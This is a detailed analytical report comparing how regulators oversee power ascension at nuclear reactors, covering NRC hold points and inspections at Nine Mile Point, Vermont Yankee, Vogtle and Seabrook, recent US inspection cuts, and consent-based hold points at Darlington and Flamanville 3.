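Nine Mile Point 2 is a boiling-water reactor in New York State. In December 2011 the NRC allowed its operator to raise the maximum power from 3,467 to 3,988 MW of heat, an increase of 15 percent. The NRC's safety evaluation set out the conditions for raising power. Strain gauges on the steam lines measured pressure fluctuations, from which engineers calculated the stress on the steam dryer.

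| Percent of old limit | Heat output | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1 percent above 100 | Steps of about 35 MW | Record the strain gauges and assess the dryer |
| 102.5, 107.5 and 112.5 | 3,554, 3,727 and 3,900 MW | Recalculate stress at the 100 most stressed points |
| 105 | 3,640 MW | Do the same, inspect the plant, send the evaluation to the NRC and wait |
| 110 | 3,814 MW | Repeat the work done at 105 percent, including the wait |
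| 115 | 3,988 MW | Complete the tests and send final reports |

At 105 and 110 percent, the operator had to wait 96 hours after the NRC's project manager confirmed receipt of the evaluation before raising power further. The two waits took at least eight days in total, in addition to the time needed to write each evaluation and have its receipt confirmed.

How long the NRC has to review an evaluation depends on when the waiting period starts. In a commitment of August 2011, the operator had offered to wait 96 hours after submitting the evaluation. If it had submitted the evaluation at 6 pm on a Friday and the project manager had first seen it at 9 am on Monday, the wait would have ended at 6 pm on Tuesday, leaving the NRC two working days. Under the licence condition, the 96 hours would have started on Monday and ended at 9 am on Friday, leaving four working days.

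The licence version also protects against a lost email. If nobody at the NRC confirms receipt, the 96 hours never begin and the reactor stays at its current power level. After that confirmation, the condition does not require the staff to reply, or even to read the evaluation.

### Results that sent the reactor back down

If the measurements were bad, the operator had to do more than wait. Engineers drew two limit curves for the strain gauges, with Level 2 as a warning and Level 1 as the more serious limit. They also calculated a stress ratio for the dryer, which is the stress the metal can withstand indefinitely divided by the fluctuating stress it actually experiences. A higher ratio is safer, and the minimum was 2.0.

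The conditions compared this ratio with a simple prediction. The forces from flowing steam normally grow with the square of its speed, so 5 percent more speed means about 10 percent more stress. If the ratio was 3.00 (an invented figure) at the old power limit, it should fall to about 2.72 at the higher speed. A ratio of 2.60 would still be well above the minimum, but it would show that stress was rising faster than the square of the steam's speed, possibly because a resonance was building up.

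| Result during the climb | What the operator had to do | What allowed power to rise again |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 reached | Stop and evaluate | An engineering justification, with new curves sent to the NRC and a 96-hour wait |
| Level 1 exceeded | Return to a power where the readings were below the curve | Documents sent to the NRC showing that the dryer was sound, plus the 96-hour wait at hold points if engineers had drawn new curves |
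| Other instruments showed a growing resonance | Stop and evaluate | Documents sent to the NRC showing that the dryer was sound |
| Stress ratio lower than the prediction | Return to a lower power where the ratio matched it | NRC approval |

The Level 2 rule came from the operator's own commitment, which the NRC chose not to make a licence requirement. The other three were licence conditions.

Only the last result brought the decision back to the NRC. This is a little odd, because exceeding Level 1 sounds more serious, yet the operator could resolve it with documents. The NRC did not explain the difference in the conditions. One possible reason is that better data can justify reducing the safety margins in a limit curve, whereas a stress ratio that falls too fast casts doubt on every forecast for higher power.

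As at Vogtle, the operator could judge results under the rules itself but needed approval to relax them. It had to ask before making the test steps larger than about 5 percent, weakening the Level 1 criteria or changing the method for drawing the curves.

### Whether a hold has ever stopped an ascent

At Vermont Yankee in 2006, the power increase stopped twice, for a total of about six weeks. Both times, instrument readings had reached a limit that the operator, Entergy, had written into its plan.

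The NRC had allowed Entergy to raise the reactor's power from 1,593 to 1,912 MW, or 120 percent of the original level. Entergy could add at most 16 MW an hour. It had to pause for 4 hours at every 40 MW, and for 96 hours at every 80 MW while NRC staff looked at the data. Entergy had promised not to raise power further if the staff found a safety concern. Level 1 corresponded to a stress of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi), the fatigue limit in the engineering code, and Level 2 to 80 percent of that.

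Entergy began raising power on 4 March. The next day, at 105 percent, readings from one of the four steam lines reached Level 2. Manoly (2006), an NRC engineering manager, recorded in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* that Entergy spent three weeks improving its computer models and measuring equipment. The highest calculated stress in the dryer was low, below 3,000 psi even with the results of two separate models added together. Because the uncertainty was now smaller, Entergy raised the limit curve. The NRC told the company on 31 March that it did not object to a rise to 110 percent.

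On 6 April, at 112.5 percent power, the same steam line reached Level 2 again, with a peak at 143 cycles a second. In a second memorandum under the same title, Manoly described how Entergy recalculated the stress and the limits. Entergy increased its allowance for one source of error from 15 to 25 percent, which lowered most of the curve, but it allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the resonance had appeared. Entergy submitted this work on 20 April, and the NRC raised no objection the next day. NRC staff had been discussing the data with the company by telephone since the reactor stopped.

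Entergy got past both stops partly by recalculating the limit it had reached. Some suspicion is reasonable when the company that wants to raise power recalculates its own limit, but the new limits are believable, mainly because people outside the company tested them against a fixed standard and another plant's data. The code limit stayed at 13,600 psi, and the calculated stress was far below it. NRC staff and consultants from Argonne National Laboratory checked the new analysis and compared the curves with measurements from Quad Cities Unit 2, the only operating US boiling-water reactor with instruments on the dryer itself. They also let the power increase continue while they were still reviewing some of Entergy's assumptions about uncertainty.

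It is hard to say whether this was a waiting period or regulator sign-off. Manoly wrote that staff "did not object", but in a letter to Massachusetts legislators on 27 April, the NRC said it had "approved" the final increase to 120 percent two days earlier. The formal requirement was only that there be no safety concern, but Entergy waited for an answer each time it reached a limit. An operator that has just reported a warning would be unwise to treat the lack of a reply as permission.

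The legislators had asked for an independent safety assessment of the plant. The NRC replied that its staff had already spent over 11,000 hours on the technical review and another 900 on an engineering inspection. NRC's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station Approved Power Uprate Application Information* lists an application in September 2003 and 45 supplements before approval in March 2006. Some questions were still open at approval, and a licence condition gave Entergy 90 days to resolve the uncertainties in its dryer analysis. In a status report on uprates that year, the NRC acknowledged settling the last key issues of a review through licence conditions, and planned to involve managers earlier in future. A waiting period can therefore allow the NRC to approve an uprate before the engineering analysis is finished, and to get the missing data from the reactor's operation.

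The NRC did not object during the holds at Nine Mile Point. Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station's *Submittal of Extended Power Uprate Steam Dryer Power Ascension Testing Information* (2012) reports that the power increase lasted from 25 June to 21 July 2012 and that the steam dryer stayed within every limit. The one interruption came on 12 July, when operators manually shut down the reactor because of a fault in the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. They had finished the measurements at 110 percent two days earlier, so the second 96-hour wait would have ended while the reactor was off or recovering.

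The first hold was still useful. Engineers had noticed a vibration of 92.5 cycles a second in one steam line. It was within limits but had not appeared in measurements from 2008 and 2010. While the reactor was held at 105 percent, they changed the settings of a branch pipe that carries steam from that line to drive an emergency cooling pump, and the vibration changed. Further tests in July and September confirmed the source. Without the hold, engineers might not have done this work until the reactor was at full power.

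In these two ascents, preset limits stopped the reactor twice and the NRC's 96-hour review never did. Two cases are too few to tell whether the reviews added little or whether operators prepared better evaluations because they knew NRC engineers would read them.

### Faster reviews for new uprates

American operators are planning many more uprates, and a presidential order requires the NRC to shorten its reviews. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, summarises two days of meetings with NRC staff in December 2025. The staff proposed to sort the parts of each application by how much scrutiny they need, and to finish reviewing even the largest uprates in 12 months. The reviews of Vermont Yankee and Nine Mile Point, which are in that largest category, each took about two and a half years. The staff also expected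 that the agency's outside advisory committee, which examined the Vermont Yankee uprate, would not need to look at most of the new ones.

The NEI summary covers the review before approval and does not mention holds while power is raised, so it is unclear whether new licences will include them. There is a good case for keeping them, because if staff spend less time on an application, more uncertainty will remain when the reactor first exceeds its old limit, and the measurements at each step will matter more. Two 96-hour holds would add eight days to a project whose review is about 18 months shorter.

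## What NRC inspectors check, and what they can stop

NRC inspectors were at Vogtle Unit 3 throughout its startup. Southern Nuclear did not need their agreement to raise power, but they could question anything they saw, and their superiors could order the reactor to shut down.

### Resident inspectors and visiting specialists

Resident inspectors are NRC employees stationed permanently at a nuclear plant. The agency assigns one to each site where construction is more than 15 percent complete, according to NRC's *AP1000 Reactor Inspection Program*, the manual chapter on starting up reactors of Vogtle's design. A site with several units also has one or two residents for operations. Residents walk through the plant, watch the control-room crew and follow up on problems reported by staff. If something goes wrong during a test, they normally do most of the initial investigation.

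Other inspectors travel from the NRC's regional office for work that needs a specialist. They can review part of a test procedure before they leave. They ask the senior resident inspector about the plant's condition and which company staff will be available, and they check in when they arrive. They brief the resident on their results before meeting the company's managers. They work nights when the test schedule requires it.

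Before the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire first went critical in 1989, the NRC sent a team of eight to assess whether it was ready. The team included a startup inspector, a radiation specialist and the plant's senior resident inspector. At Vogtle 4 in the summer of 2023, according to the NRC, a senior resident inspector who specialised in testing worked with six colleagues, including a health physicist and several construction inspectors.

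### How inspectors examine a startup test

Inspection Procedure 72304, the NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), lists 45 startup tests and requires inspectors to examine at least four from a priority list of ten. The ten include initial criticality, a loss of outside electricity and a trip from full power. Three of the ten apply only to the first AP1000 plant. Fuel loading and the timing of control-rod drops are on an optional list, and inspectors should get approval from regional managers before choosing tests from it.

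The NRC allows about 80 hours of inspection per test and 320 to 480 hours per reactor, or eight to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. Inspectors do three jobs for each test they select.

**Inspectors review the written procedure.** It should have management approval, clear acceptance criteria, a source for each critical criterion, and space to record deficiencies and repeat tests. Inspectors get the procedures early enough to raise objections while the procedures are still easy to change.

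**NRC inspectors watch the test.** They confirm that the crew is using the current version of the procedure and has met the prerequisites, and that the instruments are in calibration. They decide beforehand which readings matter most and learn what values to expect, for example that a flow should drop to a tenth of its starting value for a set number of seconds. The company must tell them the date early enough for them to attend. If they are late, the test goes ahead, and the NRC forbids them to ask for a delay. Its manual chapter also warns that asking to be told about a test does not make it a hold point; the IAEA's term for such a test is a witness point.

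**Inspectors evaluate the results** only after the company has evaluated and accepted them. They do their own technical analysis and check that no late change altered the basic purpose of the test. If a result didn't meet its criterion, they check that the company resolved the problem, that the right managers accepted the solution, and that the crew completed any repeat test. The company doesn't have to stay at its test plateau during this review.

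### Checking the decision to raise power

An older document deals directly with the step from one plateau to the next. Inspection Procedure 72600, NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), covers the 25 percent plateau in pressurised-water reactors. Inspectors review the company's evaluation of the results and its authorisation to continue. They confirm that the company has:

- finished all the tests at that plateau and resolved any anomalies;
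- put into effect the technical specifications that apply at the next power level;
- surveyed the core and plant, including the distribution of neutrons, the heat balance and any leakage of coolant;
- extrapolated the results so far and compared them with the predictions;
- determined that it is "reasonable and prudent" to continue to at least the next plateau.

The last item illustrates the inspector's role. The company judges whether continuing is reasonable and prudent, and the inspector checks that the company has made that judgement and done the work to support it.

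Suppose the peaking factor at 50 percent power is 1.93, above the limit of 1.89, as in the earlier example. An inspector following this procedure would look for a record of the failure, an explanation, and a forecast for 75 percent power. If the company blamed a faulty detector without testing it, the inspector could object that the anomaly was unresolved. If the company had tested the detector and made a plausible case, the inspector would have no failure by the company to report, even if he or she would have waited another week.

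The AP1000 manual chapter relies on Procedure 72304 and does not list 72600 among its references. The general requirements of 72304 cover individual tests and include no separate check on the decision to raise power. Vogtle's inspectors could examine that decision, but their instructions covered it less than the 1980 procedure had. Anyone writing a similar rule should keep the older check, because every test can pass even when the results together suggest a problem at the next level.

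### What inspectors found at Vogtle

The inspection report for Unit 3 covering April to June 2023, when the reactor climbed to full power, names three inspectors. They watched the crew shut the reactor down from outside the main control room in one test and trip the generator at full power in another. They reviewed the results of the shutdown test and of the simulated loss of electrical load, along with the records showing that every fuel assembly was in the right place. The NRC reported no findings.

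Inspection can come weeks after the decisions it reviews. The reactor went critical on 6 March, and the fuel-loading review in this report came at least three weeks later, though inspectors may also have looked at the loading earlier. The inspectors discussed their results with the company on 11 July, after the reactor had reached full power. The NRC issued the report on 4 August, a week after the company gave notice that power-ascension testing was complete.

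Inspectors also found problems at Unit 4, before it had any fuel. On 20 March 2023, a crew was measuring the positions of pipes and supports so that it could later check how far they moved as the plant heated up. The crew had certified that the test's prerequisites were met. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 4* (2023) reports that inspectors found that some of the measuring devices were out of calibration or had no calibration records, and that the crew had not entered them in the equipment log. After the inspectors asked about this, the company stopped the test, replaced the devices and started again.

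The NRC grades findings by colour, from Green (very low safety significance) through White and Yellow to Red. It graded this one Green, and it recorded two more Green findings at Unit 4 in the following quarter. The most serious finding in these records dates from construction in 2021, when inspectors gave a preliminary White rating to the company's failure to promptly find and fix places where electrical cables were too close together. Keeping cables apart helps prevent one fault from disabling both a safety system and its backup.

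A clean report on a small sample is only modest evidence that all the tests were sound. If 3 of the 45 tests had a serious flaw and inspectors picked four at random, they would have about a 25 percent chance of picking at least one flawed test. If they picked six, the chance would be about 36 percent. Inspectors actually concentrate on the tests that matter most rather than picking at random, and resident inspectors see a good deal of the plant outside their formal sample, but most startup tests get no full inspection.

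### From a question to an order

An inspector who objects to something can start by asking about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the NRC has several stronger tools, each involving more senior people than the last.

| Tool | Who issues it | Speed | Effect on the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal question | Any inspector | Immediate | None, unless the company chooses to act |
| Finding or violation | Inspectors, in a report that their branch chief approves | 50 days for the calibration finding at Vogtle 4 | The company must correct the problem but can usually continue |
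| Confirmatory action letter | The regional administrator, at Seabrook | The next day, at Seabrook | The company keeps to the conditions it has agreed |
| Order | A senior official acting for the Commission | Can take effect immediately | The company must obey, even if it disagrees |

A finding is a failure that the NRC considers more than minor, and is often also a violation of a regulation. The NRC treated the calibration failure as a non-cited violation. This category covers violations that have very low safety significance, were neither repeated nor deliberate, and have been entered in the company's corrective action programme. The company had 30 days to contest the violation.

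A confirmatory action letter records what a company has promised to do. The letter is not an order, but the NRC can issue one if the company breaks its promise. Under section 2.202 of its regulations, the NRC can order a company to shut down a reactor immediately if safety requires it, and the company can ask for a hearing afterwards. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, a week after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

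### The Seabrook test of June 1989

During a test at Seabrook, inspectors saw the crew break one of the test's rules. *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989), from the state attorney general's office, reconstructs the event almost minute by minute, with approximate times.

At 12:19 on 22 June, with the reactor at 3 percent power, operators switched off the main coolant pumps to show that water would keep circulating through the core by natural convection. A steam valve then stuck open and cooled the reactor too much. The water contracted as it cooled, so the level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the water under pressure, began to fall. The test procedure required operators to shut the reactor down if the level fell to 17 percent.

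The level reached 17 percent at 12:29, and the shift supervisor kept the reactor running. Staff closed the valve at 12:31, when it was at 14.5 percent. At 12:32 an NRC inspector told the startup manager that the crew was violating the limit. Two minutes later inspectors also told the test director and the assistant operations manager, and the test director passed the message to the supervisor. The supervisor ordered a shutdown at 12:36.

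According to the attorney general's office, the supervisor ordered the shutdown because pressure was rising towards a different limit. But the office did not interview the supervisor in person, and the inspectors' message had arrived two minutes earlier, so the message may have influenced the decision. Even so, about four minutes passed between the first warning and the shutdown. The first two people the inspectors approached were on the startup team, which could stop the test but not order a reactor shutdown.

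The public was never in danger. Engineers had chosen the 17 percent limit because data from lower levels would be useless, and the limit for normal operation was 5 percent. The NRC was concerned because a crew had ignored a written instruction. The next day, the regional administrator issued a confirmatory action letter, under which the company agreed to review the event, correct the causes, and get the administrator's agreement before restarting, a decision the company would otherwise have made on its own.

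The company's plan grew to 55 corrective actions. On 21 December, the company reported that it had completed them or built them into continuing programmes. The NRC told its appeal board that the administrator agreed to a restart on 9 January 1990, 200 days after the letter. The company's own work took most of that time. Seabrook also had no full-power licence until March 1990, so the letter was not the only thing keeping it from higher power.

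The Office of the Attorney General blamed both the company and the NRC for confusion over the restart. In telephone calls after the shutdown, the company had not made clear how seriously it took the violation, and NRC officials had not clearly stated what they expected before a restart. The office concluded that a regulator should state its expectations immediately, because otherwise the company alone decides what safety requires in the first hours.

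### When an objection works as a veto

These cases suggest that an objection can work much like a veto when the company has plainly broken a written rule. At Vogtle 4 the company had broken its own calibration procedure and had nothing to gain by arguing. At Seabrook the breach was equally clear, and the company accepted a formal hold within a day. Companies also have reason to comply because an inspector can telephone the regional office, and because they will need the same agency's approval for future licence changes.

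An inspector has much less leverage over matters of judgement. If the company has followed its procedure and explained a near miss, the inspector has to persuade more senior officials that the explanation is bad enough to justify a letter or an order. Meanwhile, the company may raise power. Inspectors can also miss problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, they failed for years to recognise severe corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid.

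Inspectors may have more influence than their reports show, because a company can postpone a step after an inspector's awkward question without any report mentioning it. But a designer of a safety rule shouldn't count on that influence. Inspection alone doesn't let undecided officials hold the reactor where it is, as release by consent does.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC is now reducing inspection of operating reactors. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had asked it to improve its oversight. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, required the agency to reorganise and cut staff, but allowed some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, to grow. The order also directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight.

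Since July 2025, inspectors have aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum. In February 2026, the NRC's executive director for operations proposed much larger cuts to the inspections that every operating plant receives (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). On 25 March, the commissioners approved most of the proposals and cut engineering inspections further than King had proposed (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Together with the 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections, these cuts will reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

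| | Before | After the 2025 and 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection at a typical two-unit site | 2,012 hours a year | About 1,250 hours a year |
| Engineering inspections | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year |
| Team inspection of how the company finds and fixes problems | Four people every two years | Two people every three years |
| Resident inspectors at each operating plant | At least two | At least two |

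In the 25 years before these changes, the baseline had fallen by only about 7 percent, from 2,165 hours. King justified the cuts by pointing to better performance. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Reactors have scrammed about half as often since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Some inspections also seem to have achieved little, since none of the past decade's 12 White findings on how companies handle their problems came from the biennial team inspections.

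These figures support some reduction, but they come from plants that the NRC was inspecting for about 2,000 hours a year. King acknowledged that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are enough. Almost all the reactors in the fleet had also been running for a long time, so the figures are little evidence about a new plant with new equipment and a crew still learning to run it.

The cuts do not change the minimum of four tests for an AP1000, because they apply to operating reactors and startup tests have their own inspection programme. They are more likely to affect a startup through staffing. Resident inspectors will lose a net 232 hours of baseline work and take over some of the visiting specialists' work. King expected the changes to affect staffing in the regional offices, and the commissioners want regional inspectors to learn licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts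 from oversight to licensing". Their decision sets no target for the number of inspectors. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing, which the NRC described as an improvement on earlier years.

The NRC also expects to publish fewer Green findings, because the commissioners raised the threshold for documenting a finding. Companies must still correct every violation. If inspectors apply a similar threshold to startup tests, a case like the uncalibrated instruments at Vogtle 4 might never appear in a report. According to Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners also decided in January 2026 that a White finding that a company identifies itself would no longer count in the NRC's rating of the plant. This gives companies a reason to look for their own faults, but it makes the rating a less complete record of a plant's serious faults.

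Further changes may attract less notice. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that NRC staff can now revise the oversight programme without a vote by the commissioners, and may inform them through notes that are not always public. The staff must review the new engineering inspections after two years, and the commissioners said that inspection could increase again if safety declined significantly.

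King left open whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors. Without them, the NRC would have to rely on inspectors visiting from its regional offices to watch startup tests, while it is moving some of those inspectors into licensing.

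## When the regulator must approve each stage: Canada, France and other cases

Canada and France use release by consent, so an operator there must wait for an official's signature before proceeding, whereas Vogtle's operator only had to send a notice. In the recent cases with published dates, the official signed only two to ten days after the operator's request, because the regulator had done most of its checking before the request arrived.

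### Canada's four hold points

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets hold points for reactors restarting after refurbishment, an overhaul of about three years in which crews replace major parts such as the fuel channels. So much of the equipment is new that the operator has to repeat much of a first startup. CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments* lists four steps that need approval:

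- loading fuel;
- leaving the guaranteed shutdown state, in which safeguards such as a neutron absorber dissolved in the water around the fuel channels prevent a chain reaction even if somebody makes a mistake;
- exceeding 1 percent of full power;
- exceeding 35 percent of full power.

The operator itself decides how to raise power from 35 to 100 percent, and afterwards sends the CNSC documents on what it did. The CNSC therefore gives its last consent before the reactor reaches the power levels at which heat, flow and vibration are greatest.

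The commissioners set the licence conditions and have delegated the decision on each hold to one official, the CNSC's chief regulatory operations officer. In all the recent letters that official is Ramzi Jammal.

CNSC (2019) explained the procedure before the first restart at Darlington, a plant in Ontario with four reactors. CNSC staff and the operator, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), first agree on a protocol that lists the prerequisites for each hold point, the documents OPG must send, and the deadlines for OPG to submit them and CNSC staff to assess them. The prerequisites include having systems installed, tested and available, as well as staffing levels, training and validated procedures. For the restart of Unit 2, OPG also had to complete 72 improvements it had promised, each tied to one of the hold points.

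Before the planned release date, OPG sends a first version of a completion assurance document, then sends the supporting evidence piece by piece as crews finish the work. The final version confirms that the work is complete and accounts for any open items. Meanwhile, the regulator's staff at the plant carry out inspections and technical reviews with specialists from Ottawa, according to CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*. The staff write an assessment and recommend a decision, and the official signs the consent.

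This oversight takes a lot of staff time. The CNSC estimated its checks on the Unit 2 refurbishment at about 4,500 days of staff time, or roughly 20 years of work for one person. That estimate covers the whole overhaul as well as the restart. The CNSC had completed 23 inspections by February 2019.

OPG also has its own hold points. OPG (2026) told community representatives that Unit 4 had cleared the company's fifth restart hold point together with the second regulatory one, when the project team handed the reactor back to the operations staff. The regulator's consent is required in addition to the company's internal release.

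### Three days at Darlington Unit 4

OPG began refurbishing Unit 4 in July 2023. By 26 February 2026 the reactor was running at 30 percent power, according to CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026). OPG asked to go above 35 percent on Wednesday 4 March, and Jammal consented on Saturday 7 March in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (2026). Jammal had dealt with the earlier steps just as quickly, in the corresponding letters for Hold Points 1 (2025), 2 (2026) and 3 (2026).

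| Step at Unit 4 | OPG's request | Staff assessment | Consent | Days from request to consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel | 22 August 2025 | 28 August | 28 August | 6 |
| Leave the guaranteed shutdown state | 17 January 2026 | 19 January | 19 January | 2 |
| Exceed 1 percent | 12 February 2026 | 16 February | 16 February | 4 |
| Exceed 35 percent | 4 March 2026 | 7 March | 7 March | 3 |

Three days is too short to review a reactor restart from scratch, but by the time OPG made its formal request, the two sides had long since agreed what it had to show, and the staff had been receiving the evidence as OPG produced it. The staff only had to confirm that the list was complete and deal with whatever was still open. For Unit 2 in 2019, Jammal's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* cites a staff assessment dated 21 October, two weeks before the formal request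 of 4 November.

The CNSC took 15 days in all to approve the four requests at Unit 4. The last consent came 197 days after the first request, so the regulator accounts for at most 8 percent of that time, and probably less, since crews could keep testing below each limit while they waited. OPG's own work took up the longest gap, the 142 days between the first consent and the second request. World Nuclear News' *Darlington refurb completed ahead of schedule, under budget* gives August 2026 as the original date for the unit's return to power, so the holds did not make the project late.

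The dates also show a weakness. In 2019 the CNSC planned for staff to make their recommendation at least seven working days before the scheduled release, which would give the official time to consider it. At Unit 4, every staff assessment has the same date as the consent. The protocol for Unit 4 may have set a different interval, and Jammal had presumably seen drafts. Still, Jammal, whose approval is the safeguard, had less than a day with each finished assessment. OPG sent one request on a Saturday and had its answer on the Monday, and the final consent came on a Saturday. Such speed is good service, but it also suggests that schedule pressure affects the regulator as well as the operator.

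### Consent with work still unfinished

The third consent at Unit 4, which allowed the reactor to exceed 1 percent power, came with a special condition. Jammal wrote that OPG had met all the prerequisites, and also mentioned the "large number of items being deferred" from that hold. OPG had sent messages about deferrals on 12, 14 and 15 February, and the consent came on 16 February. One message covered open items on several systems, apparently including emergency coolant injection, which floods the core if it loses its normal cooling water.

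CNSC staff had concluded that postponing the items would not appreciably increase the risk, and many may have been paperwork. But OPG had moved a number of them to dates after the fourth and last regulatory hold. Once a reactor has passed that hold, the CNSC can no longer withhold consent if the work isn't done. Jammal therefore asked OPG to report when it completed the items, to give firm dates for anything left until after the refurbishment, and to confirm the rest by the company's own final hold point. The CNSC opened an action item to track them.

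A hold point can become less effective in this way even if no one refuses or evades anything. The operator and the staff agree to defer work one item at a time, and each deferral may be sensible. A rule could limit the damage by requiring a published count of deferred items at each stage and forbidding the operator to defer safety-related items past the last hold.

The same thing has happened in new construction. OPG is building a small reactor next to the old plant and needed consent before installing the reactor building's foundation. CNSC staff agreed to move four commitments from that hold to the next, which cut the list from 24 to 20. The four included information on the containment design and on how equipment would withstand earthquakes. The staff expected no added risk because OPG had resolved every high-priority comment about the first hold. In late February 2026, 9 of the 20 commitments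 were still open. OPG applied for consent on 25 March, and Jammal gave it on 30 March in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (2026).

The staff can add requirements as well as postpone them. Before Darlington's Unit 1 went above 35 percent in November 2024, they required OPG to oversee the restart and the unit's readiness more closely, to minimize operational problems. Jammal recorded in *Darlington NGS* that OPG had done this to the staff's satisfaction before the consent. This condition was stronger than the one at Unit 4, because the reactor could not go above 35 percent until OPG had met it.

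### Three approvals at Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, on the coast of Normandy, is a large pressurised-water reactor of the EPR design, operated by Électricité de France (EDF). The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, authorised its commissioning on 7 May 2024 in *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024), which all five ASN commissioners signed. In January 2025 ASN merged with the state's technical research institute and became ASNR.

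The May decision allowed EDF to load fuel without asking again. EDF itself had to check that the core matched the approved design and that it had dealt with any defects repairable only with the fuel out. It needed further consent for three later steps.

| Step | EDF's request | Consent | When the reactor took the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criticality | 30 August 2024 | 2 September 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
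| Above 25 percent | 21 January 2025, with a supplement on 29 January | 31 January 2025 | April 2025 |
| Above 80 percent | 2 December 2025, with further letters on 8 and 11 December | 12 December 2025 | December 2025, reaching 100 percent on the 14th |

EDF's file for first criticality had to contain the test results, a report on the fuel loading, a list of reservations about the tests, and a list of every temporary device still installed in the plant. EDF also had to list each unrepaired defect in equipment important to safety, justify leaving it and give a date for fixing it. An internal EDF commission reviewed the test results, and EDF had to submit the commission's report too. According to ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024), EDF sent that report on 28 August, two days before the formal request.

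ASN examined the file and carried out five unannounced inspections before it agreed. It had also made spot checks while crews loaded the fuel and ran the pre-critical tests. In its public notice, ASN (2024) said it had also analysed the significant events EDF had reported since May and the company's corrective actions.

EDF was supposed to apply at least four working days before planned criticality, but it applied on a Friday and the reactor went critical the following Tuesday. ASN did not explain the short notice in its decision. EDF may have planned a later date and then moved faster than it expected. Still, a minimum notice period is less useful when an official is willing to answer within one working day.

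Before going above 25 percent power, EDF had to show that the core monitoring and protection system was available and that its settings were conservative. It also had to supply the results of the core physics tests, with its internal reviewers' opinion where its own rules required one. ASNR examined these results, along with recent events and inspections (ASNR, *Flamanville EPR*, 2025), and gave its formal consent in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025).

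EDF had to send the last file after the tests at 60 percent power and update it after those at 80 percent, much as OPG sends its completion document twice. During 2025 ASNR examined core tests at several power levels and the plant's response to large disturbances, including a turbine trip and the loss of all outside electricity. It carried out a dedicated inspection for the loss-of-power test. Another test was islanding, in which the reactor disconnects from the grid and powers only itself. EDF also had to report to ASNR at least weekly until the reactor first reached full power, so ASNR had already seen results before December.

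ASNR gave its agreement in *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), signed by the same deputy director general who had signed the two earlier consents. It agreed because EDF's evidence was satisfactory and spot checks since the 25 percent stage had revealed nothing to call the reactor's fitness into question. This is a weaker claim than saying every test was sound. EDF assesses more than 1,500 safety criteria during the startup, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the regulator checks a sample. Even under release by consent, most of the evidence comes from the operator, and only the operator has examined all of it.

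The French rules also specify when a consent stops being valid, which the published Canadian letters do not. For example, if a pump fails after ASN has agreed to first criticality but before the reactor starts, EDF must promptly report the failure and the planned repair. If ASN replies that it considers the repair significant, the consent lapses and EDF has to apply again. A similar rule applies if EDF shuts the reactor down after first criticality to correct a defect. These rules address a problem that any approval system has, which is that the plant may change after the file describing it is written.

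### Who caused the delay in France

ASNR considered the two power increases for a total of 20 days, counting from EDF's first letter about each. The reactor took 467 days to go from first criticality to full power, so waiting for the regulator can account for at most about 4 percent of that time.

Work on the Flamanville plant caused much more of the delay than ASNR's approvals did. ASNR approved power above 25 percent on 31 January 2025, but EDF took the reactor off the grid in February for maintenance and reconnected it only in April. Nuclear Engineering International reports that crews worked on a cooling system and the turbine generator and adjusted the bearings that guide the turbine's rotors. The reactor missed its mid-year target for full power while no request was pending with ASNR, and in August EDF moved the target to before the end of autumn. World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR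 reaches full power* reports that ASNR gave its December consent on a Friday and the reactor reached full power at 11:37 that Sunday.

The plant's operating rules also capped power at 80 percent, as a precaution connected with the control of the reactor's average temperature. EDF applied to lift the cap in April 2025, and ASNR agreed 27 days later in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-028804* (2025). The reactor still needed the separate consent in December, when EDF had the test results to support it.

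Responsibility for delay is harder to assign for the years before fuel loading. EDF applied for the commissioning authorisation in June 2021, and ASN granted it 35 months later, after extending its own deadline in April 2023. During that time EDF updated the application nine times, the last time one week before the decision, and it declared only on 24 April 2024 that it was ready to take over operation of the plant. Neither the application nor the reactor was finished much earlier than the approval, so slow regulation alone doesn't explain the 35 months.

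EDF also spent time on repairs, some of them to components ASN had complained about. Critics could count those repairs as regulatory delay, which is reasonable if a repair was unnecessary. But if the weld or valve was defective, the defect caused the delay, and the regulator only found it or refused to ignore it. The reactor started about 12 years late, and the three formal consents account for at most about three weeks of that.

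### Finland, Britain and older American licences

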